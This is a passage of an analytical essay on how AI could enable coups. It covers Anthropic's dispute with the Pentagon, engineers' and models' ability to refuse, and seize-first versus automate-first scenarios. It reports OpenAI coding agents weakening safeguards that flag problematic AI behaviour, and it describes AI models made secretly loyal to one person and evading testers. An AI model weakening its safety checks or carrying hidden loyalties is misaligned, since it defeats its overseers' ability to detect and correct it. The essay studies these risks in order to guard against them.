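Russia's treatment of its IT workers is Gunitsky's main evidence that regimes already know they need engineers. When specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it gave IT workers waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime can't know in advance which few engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to hold on to the whole profession.

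Russian banks, telephone networks and arms factories needed programmers too, so the concessions don't show that the Kremlin was worried about the people running its surveillance, though that is plausible. But they show that programmers can refuse by emigrating, which is much harder for a conscript or a provincial tax official. In December 2022 Maksut Shadaev, the minister who later said AI could replace half of Russia's officials, estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year. He added that most still worked for Russian companies, so leaving the country often didn't mean they had stopped helping.

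### Suppliers in another country

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems, so they will have to rent them. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, not state agencies. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of government operations to AI agents, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate its flagship AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky concludes that a Gulf monarchy's digital praetorians would answer partly to the US government.

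In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic then shut the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A ministry abroad that relied on the models would have lost them through a decision it had no say in.

But the interruption lasted less than a month and affected only two models, so most customers could presumably switch to others. A ruler could also prepare by keeping a copy of a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since nobody can withdraw a copy he already holds. He would need his own chips and engineers to run it, and it might be less capable than the best rented models, but he may not need the best model to police a city.

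Rulers have long chosen foreign guards because foreigners have few local allies and little chance of taking the throne. Gunitsky mentions the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard and a battalion of foreigners that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for in 2011 to put down internal revolts. A foreign AI supplier is attractive for the same reasons. The supplier restrains the ruler only if it or its government objects to what he is doing, and governments often support friendly autocrats.

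The June order has a different meaning for a would-be autocrat in the United States, because his own officials would issue such orders. He would depend on foreigners mainly for chips, most of which come from Taiwan, and the chips he already had could run for years.

### Which engineers AI can replace

Gunitsky says AI systems don't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", but he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would. If AI took over the engineers' work too, the digital praetorians would be temporary.

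OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how much coding agents speed up the company's own research, provides some of the best evidence on this. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase may not reflect the agents' ability alone.

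Research projects consist of many such tasks. The last column is a rough calculation of how often agents would finish five in a row, assuming each success is independent and nobody helps.

| Task | Completed unaided | Five in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% | 2% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% | 0.5% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 31% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 0.1% |

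People therefore still have to rescue most projects, which fits the company's remark, quoted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), that "humans are still central to AI development". But the remaining work is unevenly spread. Monitoring a training run means watching a model for problems while it learns. Serving code runs the finished model for users. The engineers who write that code can influence which version of a model answers a request and who has access, and some could take the service down.

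If agents continue to do better at monitoring than at serving code, an AI company would lose human witnesses before it lost the people who can switch a model off. Someone watching a training run might notice that a model was learning from data nobody could explain. An agent might notice too, but it would report to whoever gave it the job. OpenAI's 79% figure covers problems in training runs generally and doesn't measure whether agents would catch a deliberate attempt to make a model loyal to one person. In an October incident report mentioned by EconoTimes, OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

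A ruler could start dismissing engineers before AI can replace all of them. In a hypothetical survey in the same report, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the coding agents. A ruler who could cut his technical staff by that much could dismiss the people he trusted least.

A would-be autocrat may also need much less human help than OpenAI does. OpenAI's figures describe work at a company that is trying to improve its models, but someone who already controls a capital city could run last year's model unchanged. Researchers who design new models would then have lost most of their leverage, because he would already have the model he needed. He would still need the people who keep the chips running, repair faults and connect the model to cameras, weapons and payment systems. Eventually he would need researchers again, as opponents learned to fool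 the old model.

Engineers can see their replacement coming. A researcher who hands tasks to AI agents every day can watch their success rate rise, whereas a police officer may have no idea how soon a robot could do her job. By the logic of the worked example, this makes the researcher harder to recruit, though he can also see how little time he has left to refuse. Forecasts of when AI could replace the best researchers differ, but some put it within a couple of years.

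### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI supplier openly refused a government's demand. The dispute shows how quickly a government can punish a supplier and find another. It is only a partial test of what a company would do in a coup, because the customer was a lawful government arguing about a contract and no one was trying to seize power.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February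 to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account of events.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would accept only the limits in US law, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

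Anthropic's rivals were ready to supply the military before the deadline passed. Elon Musk's xAI agreed on 23 February to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified network on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. By the next day it was saying that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to a timeline published by KFGO. Duffy reports in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI also claimed to have obtained all the safety terms Anthropic wanted.

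Anthropic kept its restrictions, and its stand may have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for similar ones. But its refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without a supplier for even a day, and xAI had accepted the wording that Anthropic rejected. The dispute didn't interrupt military operations either, since Duffy writes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran hours after the designation, with the help of Anthropic's tools. A company can decline new terms while its product stays in use under the old ones. The 180 days allowed for removal suggest that the Pentagon could not replace Claude everywhere at once, so a supplier that withdrew its model might have had more leverage than one that only refused to change a contract.

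The department used two separate legal grounds for the punishment, so two courts reviewed it, and they disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

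Gunitsky and Schneier attribute much the same fear to dictators, who worry that the people who maintain a system could alter it without the customer's consent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklist, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her distinction matters while a would-be autocrat still needs human cooperation, because a government that punishes open refusal as if it were sabotage gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about both.

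Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

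### Refusal by employees

An AI company's leaders may themselves try to seize power, in which case only the company's own staff could refuse to help. Forethought lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

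During the Anthropic dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to hold the same two lines as Anthropic. The letter argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which would work only while none of them knew where the others stood. In terms of Singh's theory of coups, the signatories were trying to create common knowledge among suppliers. They were too late, because xAI had already signed with the Pentagon and one willing supplier was enough to defeat the plan.

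AI engineers have shown that they can act together quickly, but not always to restrain a leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose job was to keep a check on the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman from that post. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and it got Altman reinstated within five days.

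One or two people can't make a threat like that, but they can warn outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that Korbak said managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

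Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages. AI companies have good reasons to control sensitive information, because a careless disclosure could help a thief or a competitor. Rules that protect this information could also stop an engineer from reporting a model with a secret loyalty, and the engineer may not know whether the company would treat a warning as safety work or as a breach of trust.

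The dispute drew public attention to how OpenAI deals with outside evaluators, but there is no sign so far that it changed what the company builds. OpenAI could give the work to other staff, so no rival supplier had to fill a gap. By the company's own count, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the main effect may be to make refusing riskier for the colleagues who stayed. In the worked example, even a modest penalty for refusing made enforcers much easier to recruit.

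### AI models that refuse

If machines replace the people who could refuse, developers could train the machines to refuse too. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs. It compares a refusal by Claude to the way "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly or by concealment. These criteria would work better for an obvious coup than for an executive coup. A request to draft one emergency regulation may be lawful, and a model given only that request has even less context than the official who sends it. People could also lie to the model about what is happening, as plotters have often lied to soldiers.

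A model has some advantages over a human enforcer. It has no family to threaten and no career to protect. If it refuses reliably, every copy of it refuses, so a plotter can't look for a few willing copies the way Argentina's army could look for willing officers.

But this uniformity also helps the plotter. An officer who sounds out colleagues about a coup risks being reported to the authorities each time, whereas someone with a private copy of a model can try different requests in secret and start again after every refusal. If the model wrongly complied with one such request in a hundred, and the attempts were independent, 500 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. A request that worked reliably on one copy would work on every copy.

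The main doubt is that whoever trains a model can change it. Xu Qinxian's superiors could replace him but couldn't alter his conscience, whereas a developer can retrain a model until it no longer refuses, and the change applies to every copy that receives the update. Under the constitution, Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector but should not express disagreement by "resisting shut-down and retraining". Anthropic has a good reason for this, because training might accidentally give a model bad values, and the model would then be dangerous if it could block correction. But it means that Claude's refusal can protect people against its users and not, in the end, against its developer.

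A ruler who wants to retrain a model to obey needs its weights, enough chips and a few skilled engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Training models to refuse therefore makes a seizure of power harder, as long as retraining them requires human help. It adds much less difficulty if the ruler can buy a model that never refused, or if someone can retrain the model without colleagues noticing.

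The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that military buyers might prefer models that don't refuse orders. According to ABC News, the appeals court's majority considered Claude's built-in restrictions part of the evidence that it could be unreliable in military operations. If armed forces keep choosing suppliers on that basis, models that refuse may be common in offices but rare in the systems that direct weapons. A legislature could counter this by requiring military models to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as many countries already require of soldiers, and by requiring someone outside the chain of command to test whether they do.

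## Scenarios of seizing power first or automating first

A leader who wants machines that obey only him could get them before or after he takes power. If he seizes power first, he depends on human supporters and replaces them later. If he automates first, he acquires the machines under lawful authority and seizes power when few people are left who could refuse to cooperate.

Forethought's coup report includes five short scenarios in which somebody takes power. In three of them, the machines are in place beforehand. In one of the other two, officers secure the capital while the army is still largely human. In the other, a head of state dissolves the legislature after a run of landslide election victories. None of the five describes how the winner then replaces his helpers, although the report argues that he could, so the scenarios describe automating first in much more detail than seizing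 first.

### Seizing power first

Seizing power first requires a conspiracy, which any recruit might report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general has to let 30 people into the plot and that each has a 3% chance of reporting it. There is then a 60% chance that at least one of them will. If AI could do enough of the planning for him to manage with six people, the chance would fall to 17%. He would still need some military units to take the capital and others to stand aside.

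If a would-be autocrat seizes power first, his recruits know they are joining a coup, but they may not know that he means to replace them. They are more likely to find out after the takeover, when he starts buying machines to guard his palace. He will still need them for several years, along with engineers, suppliers and tax officials, and the recruits will have good reason to distrust his promises. They are also armed, organised and experienced at overthrowing a government. In Ghana, for example, fellow officers removed Acheampong.

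The new ruler has some advantages over a plotter who has not yet taken power. He controls the budget, with no legislature to attach conditions to it, and he can jail people who object. The people best placed to stop him are therefore his own allies, who might rather put one of themselves in charge than restore the constitution.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that the rulers of countries such as China and Russia had already basically accomplished at least the first half of an executive coup, and could use their power to push loyal AI through society. He admitted that preventing this sometimes felt "a bit hopeless". He mainly suggested that other people who still have some power in those countries should recognise the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler. Those people would include many of the supporters the ruler might later replace.

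### Automating first

In Davidson's example of this order, the president needs no brilliant strategy. Tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI should obviously follow the commander-in-chief, and points out that drones have never checked whether an order is legal. Critics object that he could use such a force to stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to get his way. Afterwards he ignores one legal limit after another. When people protest, drones force them to go home, probably without shooting many, because he still wants his rule to seem legitimate.

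Institutions can build such a force without anyone intending a coup, because competition alone can push them to automate, as *Gradual Disempowerment* explains. Forethought suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they happened to be in a position to do it.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a fictional official named Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test the systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves takes over.

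In all three scenarios where automation comes first, the seizure begins when a lawful authority obstructs the plotter. Reeves moves against a president who is escalating a conflict, another president moves against a legislature that opposes his plans, and a company leader moves when the government tries to break up his firm. A legislature that waits for a clear sign of danger before acting might therefore provoke the seizure it is trying to prevent.

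Opponents have better options while the autonomous weapons are still on order. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and that these weapons have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. More tentatively, it suggests a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising at home, and they could still refuse. The ban would have to be built into the weapons, because a president already breaking the law could ignore a purely legal ban.

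### The two orders compared

The table puts the stages side by side. The last column is a judgement based on the scenarios and on the historical cases.

| Stage | Who must cooperate | What they can see coming | What opponents can do | Likeliest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seize first: plotting | Officers, aides, a few officials | The coup, but perhaps not their own replacement | Report it, move suspect officers | Somebody talks |
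| Seize first: takeover | Units in the capital, with the rest standing aside | The coup, once it is announced | Vote, broadcast, refuse orders | Undecided units expect it to fail |
| Seize first: replacement | Supporters, engineers, suppliers, tax officials | Their own replacement | Strike, leave, back a rival | Allies remove the ruler before the machines are ready |
| Automate first: building | Legislators, contractors, engineers, testers | New weapons and cheaper services | Attach conditions, split contracts | The machines arrive late or with real checks |
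| Automate first: handover of work | Officers and officials | The loss of their jobs | Insist on shared command | The leader loses office |
| Automate first: takeover | A few technicians, perhaps nobody | The coup, but very late | Shut machines down, use forces he doesn't control | The machines don't obey as he expected |

A plotter who automates first gets help far more easily than one who must recruit officers for a crime. But his helpers owe him no loyalty, and they may build checks into the system because their contract requires it.

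### A president, a general and a company leader

A president has the least need for secrecy. Davidson points out that a president can openly demand loyal systems and claim a legitimate reason at every step. American law might not stop this. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its literal text would rule out a robot army that obeys the president. In most democracies, though, a president's time in office is limited, and a successor would inherit whatever he had built.

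A general is in nearly the opposite position. He already commands armed people, but he can't set his own budget, and he may retire or change posts before a large programme is finished. He would also find it hard to argue that the machines should obey him rather than the president. Automation would usually move control of force away from generals, towards the head of state or the companies that supply the AI, although Forethought mentions a senior officer who abuses military purchasing to build a personal guard. An ambitious general would therefore do better to act early, with human troops.

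A company leader has no troops and no lawful authority over anyone else's. Davidson notes that companies have occasionally arranged coups, as American fruit firms did in poor countries, but he knows of no weapons manufacturer that has tried to take over its own country. A takeover would have required soldiers to use the weapons and several manufacturers to work together. A single dominant supplier of autonomous weapons would face neither obstacle.

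In *Could a company overpower nations?*, published by Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes how one AI supplier could become dominant. She argues that governments will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading companies are currently within months of each other, but that gap could become enormous once AI does most AI research. If progress ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company for protection against that company's own AI. If its systems obeyed the chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

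Cotra's argument depends heavily on how fast AI progress becomes, as she says. It also has the government doing little while the company pulls ahead. A state can clearly act against a company while the state still has other suppliers. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and blacklisted it over a contract. Anthropic has kept both its terms and its leaders, so one commentator summarised in *Questioning Power* goes too far in concluding that the company must accept a subservient position or the government would destroy it or remove its leadership. A state would have much less freedom to act against a company if its own police and army ran on that company's systems.

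The company leader must also hide what he is doing. Davidson imagines a company that gives a model a secret loyalty, which someone discovers five years later by running a new test on a stored copy. The leader would have to decide whether to go ahead without knowing what tests people would later invent.

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but she worries that a tighter race would leave them less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so that nobody else falls far behind, and to train models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would need to check that companies followed both rules. The first rule might help less against a president, who could try to stop a company from selling to his opponents.

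### Automating under an emergency

A leader can also alternate between seizing power and automating. He might remove one legal check, use his new freedom to automate one agency, and then use that agency against the next check. Each step needs fewer helpers than a full coup and less time than automating the whole state.

In Forethought's executive coup scenario, which relies more on political skill than on robots, a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help his party win elections and help him prosecute selected opponents. They also carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, which gives him an excuse for emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and meets no effective resistance.

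A real emergency would serve as well as an invented one. Forethought mentions wars, pandemics, natural disasters and political unrest as times when leaders could deploy AI with little oversight. An emergency can let a government skip competitive bidding, hearings and tests. It does much less to speed up building factories or training repair crews, so it helps most with software that runs on equipment the state already owns. The emergency also has to last long enough for the automation to happen. President Yoon's martial law in 2024 ended within hours.

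A leader might also win power because voters are angry about AI. Matthew Botvinick (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, warns that this anger could bring to power people who would use AI for absolute domination. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks the United States urgently needs AI safety legislation, but complains that much of the debate has turned into indignation at symbols such as data centres and at the heads of AI companies. In his account, the idea that a few corrupt oligarchs had captured the government dominated the 2026 midterm campaign. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, from opposite ends of American politics, spoke on this theme at a meeting in Washington in September.

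If Botvinick is right, a leader could take control of the AI companies with the public's enthusiastic support. Engineers who objected would seem to be defending their billionaire employers, and seizing the companies' systems would look like democratic control. But he is warning of a possibility, and voters who want to rein in AI companies may instead elect someone who does that. Stronger public oversight would also make it harder for a company leader to stage a coup.

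How the government uses its control matters more than whether it takes control. Davidson thinks the current checks on AI companies are so weak that a carefully designed central project could lower the risk of a coup. He still prefers several regulated companies, because a president who controls the only project has no independent supplier that could refuse him or check the AI for hidden loyalties.

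### How far to trust the scenarios

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible and identify the steps on which the outcome depends. Reeves's plan needs one project far ahead of all the others, permission to replace the human researchers, an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and testers who fail to detect the loyalty. Opponents who prevented any one of these would probably stop that plan. They can see that a second supplier would help even if they don't know how likely the plan is.

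Scenarios are much weaker evidence of how likely a seizure is, or of which order a plotter would choose. In Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), the head of an AI company gains power gradually through political persuasion. In an earlier version, he stages a military coup. The AI Futures Project, which published the story, had already written two endings to its *AI 2027* scenario, and no chief executive takes over in either. In one, AI systems escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI in time, and the chief executive is only one member of a committee that oversees it.

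Kastner calls the story in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* one of a few that seem about equally likely, and openly assumes a power-hungry chief executive. The story also draws heavily on Forethought's report, so the two shouldn't count as independent support for the same conclusion. Its plausibility also depends heavily on how capable the AI is assumed to be. One commenter doubted that subtle bias in a company's AI could multiply the odds of success by more than ten, but found the story more plausible after learning that its AI was "wildly superhuman" at politics.

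Other authors choose scenarios partly for variety. The five in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* range from a new slump in AI to an explosion in its abilities, and the centre says it chose them both to provoke thought and for their plausibility. Governments can test a policy against all five, but they can't conclude that each has a one-in-five chance.

Assigning probabilities to the steps doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, Davidson was asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He said 10% and called the figure "very made up". To explain it, he suggested two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or the executive might succeed. If each step had a 20% chance instead, the result would be 4%, and there is no way to tell from a scenario which number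 is right.

### Whether automating first is safer for the plotter

The case for automating first is that a plotter can do most of it without asking anyone to break the law. If he never sees an opportunity to seize power, he remains a president or a chief executive. The consequences of a failed coup are far worse. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in 1992 and spent two years in prison. He won the presidency in an election in 1998 and then weakened the checks on his power from inside the government, in what Davidson considers the best example of an executive coup.

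But success isn't likely just because failure would do the plotter little harm. Automating an army takes years of budgets and contracts, and he has to stay in charge throughout. If a programme takes six years and there is a 15% chance each year that he loses office or the programme loses its funding (both invented figures), he has only a 38% chance of seeing it through. The finished machines might then belong to the opponent who beat him. He may also lose public support. Anastasopoulos warns in ECPS's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview about AI and populism, that replacing officials with AI can erode "democratic legitimacy", and a leader who wants each step to look lawful can't easily do without it.

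Delay also gives rivals time. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and usually failed once they slowed down and the threatened states formed coalitions. By the same reasoning, the essay considers a single dominant company or government much less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years. Inside one country, the navy, the provinces and competing companies might all acquire their own AI systems while the president was building his. Davidson suggests putting two companies' systems into the same robot, one to control it and the other with the power to shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

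A president who automates first also risks relying on machines that aren't loyal to him. A general can talk to his officers and watch how they behave, though he may misjudge them, but the president has to trust engineers or other AI systems to tell him whom the machines will obey. Davidson pointed out that a president could stage a successful coup with AI that only seems loyal, and later lose power to it. Filan, the interviewer, hoped that this risk would deter the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life and might not accept even a 5% chance of disaster. Davidson doubted it, because a company that had already decided its AI was safe enough to sell would probably trust it with a coup too. But he agreed that a company worried about its AI would hesitate to push it into the military faster than competitors pushed theirs, which a coup would probably require.

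So automating first protects a plotter from betrayal by fellow conspirators, but it takes years, during which he can lose office, money or control of the machines. It looks safest for a popular president with no strong rivals and a long time in office, and for an autocrat who already faces few checks. It is hardly an option for a general near retirement. If AI shortened the building time from six years to one, the 38% in the example would rise to 85%, and automating first would become much more attractive to anyone in office.

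Opponents of this order also don't have to prove a plot. Stopping a conspiracy means accusing particular people, often on thin evidence, but a legislature can require two suppliers and a second approval for large operations while assuming that the current president is entirely honest. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support such rules as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power. That reason weakens once a leader can see that he will be the one able to do it.

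## Scenarios of a handover that nobody notices

Legislators can attach conditions to an automated army only if they realise in time that they need to. Soldiers, officials and engineers might hand over their work in small pieces, for reasons that seem sensible each time, and lose their power to refuse before anyone has asked them to do anything wrong. The automation might serve no hidden purpose, a leader might conceal his purpose, or the machines might secretly obey someone other than their buyers.

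### Automation that nobody intends as a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025; published as *Position*) argues that small improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. People have some of that influence because they can vote, and the rest because institutions can't work without them. The second kind disappears as machines take over the work.

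For the security forces, the argument is that a government that has automated its army and police loses less when people refuse to serve. It can also control protests with fewer officers who might sympathise with the crowd. Nobody has to intend this result, because a defence minister who buys drones to keep soldiers alive contributes to it as much as one who wants a dictatorship.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that a society would slide this far without resisting. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, as if people were onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may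 organise better than earlier ones did.

His examples are better evidence that people will notice than that they will win. The textile workers knew what the machines were doing to them, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the mills kept the machines. The workers were also fighting for their livelihoods. A sergeant whose unit is given a robot that clears mines has no such grievance, and may never think of the robot as a step towards a government that doesn't need human soldiers.

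Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power by accident, unless their AI was misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). These people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

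People with formal power sometimes become figureheads, but the change can be obvious to everyone. The English crown, for example, lost much of its power only after Parliament's side had beheaded one king and driven out another.

Despite his objection, Davidson accepts the part of the argument that matters for rule by a small group, which is that most people could lose their influence while a few owners, executives and officials keep theirs, without any of them setting out to seize power. He also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. It would, but soldiers and officials need to respond while others still need their cooperation, and they may understand the problem best only after that need has ended.

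### The handover inside AI companies

The best-documented handover so far is happening at the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, collects the companies' own figures. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. AI leads a task when AI agents do most of it from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. Each week, software flags about 100,000 records of the agents' activity as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

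Anthropic's staff almost certainly noticed this, since the company published the figures. Outsiders know much less, because each company chooses what to disclose and measures it in its own way. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, but the same change would also help an executive plotting to seize power, because fewer colleagues would be in a position to notice an odd instruction.

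### Small legal steps

For years, political scientists have studied takeovers that offer no obvious moment to resist. Nancy Bermeo observed in 2016 that open coups had become rarer, while elected leaders more often weakened the checks on their power one at a time, usually by legal means.

Barry Weingast's 1997 model of the rule of law helps explain why small steps work. Citizens can stop a ruler who oversteps if enough of them resist together, but first they have to agree on what counts as overstepping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president needs 100 officials and that 30 refusing at once would stop him. He takes ten small steps. At each one, ten more officials reach their personal limit and refuse, and he replaces them. By the end, all 100 of the original officials have refused, but he has never faced more than ten refusals at a time. If 30 of them had agreed on the same limit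 beforehand, he would have failed when he reached it.

Venezuela shows how hard it can be to choose that limit. Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 promising a new constitution. The old one had no procedure for calling an assembly to replace it, but the supreme court allowed a referendum on calling one, and voters approved. His supporters won more than 90% of the seats in the assembly. Voters then approved the assembly's constitution, which lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. In 2004 his allies in the legislature expanded the supreme court from 20 judges to 32. In 2007 the government declined to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a critical television channel. Voters abolished term limits in 2009.

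A judge or colonel could find a legal argument for each of these steps, and a majority of voters supported several of them. Those who resisted early did badly. In April 2002, military officers and business leaders removed Chávez from power for two days. The president they installed dissolved the legislature and the supreme court, which made the rebels look like the greater threat to democracy, and loyal troops brought Chávez back. That winter, much of the state oil company went on strike, and Chávez fired about 18,000 of its employees. The political scientist Laura Gamboa, who compared Venezuela with Colombia, argues that by using such tactics, the opposition lost its legitimacy and its positions in the state.

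Opponents who waited had a clearer case against the government but less power to act on it. In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won control of the legislature. The supreme court, by then full of government allies, blocked its laws and in March 2017 briefly took over its powers. More than 100 people died in the months of protest that followed, and the army remained loyal to Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro.

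But Venezuelans did notice, and huge crowds marched against Chávez in 2002, just over three years into his presidency. His opponents disagreed about how serious the danger was and what it justified, and many other Venezuelans supported him.

Automating a force could cause even less alarm than packing a court, because buying a machine doesn't take away anyone's rights. Each rule about the machines might also look normal. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called Hungary's system after 2010 a "Frankenstate", put together from laws that each had a counterpart in some respectable democracy. Similarly, one democracy might have a single drone command, another might let its president approve operations alone in an emergency, and a third might keep its military software secret. A leader who adopted all three could defend each by pointing to the country that already had it. Legislators would have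 to judge the three together, but they usually vote on one measure at a time.

If ten officials refused at each step, a leader could replace them with machines instead of finding ten willing people. Chávez still needed soldiers and oil workers throughout.

### Loyalties that pass from one AI to the next

If AI systems had a secret loyalty, even the people who build and inspect them might not know whom the systems obey. Forethought suggests how such a loyalty could spread with very little human help. A chief executive who had already replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design the next, and so on, until an army bought one of the descendants. The army might inspect it thoroughly and still be too late, because the loyalty would have been introduced years earlier inside the company. The inspectors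 might also have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model and its training data.

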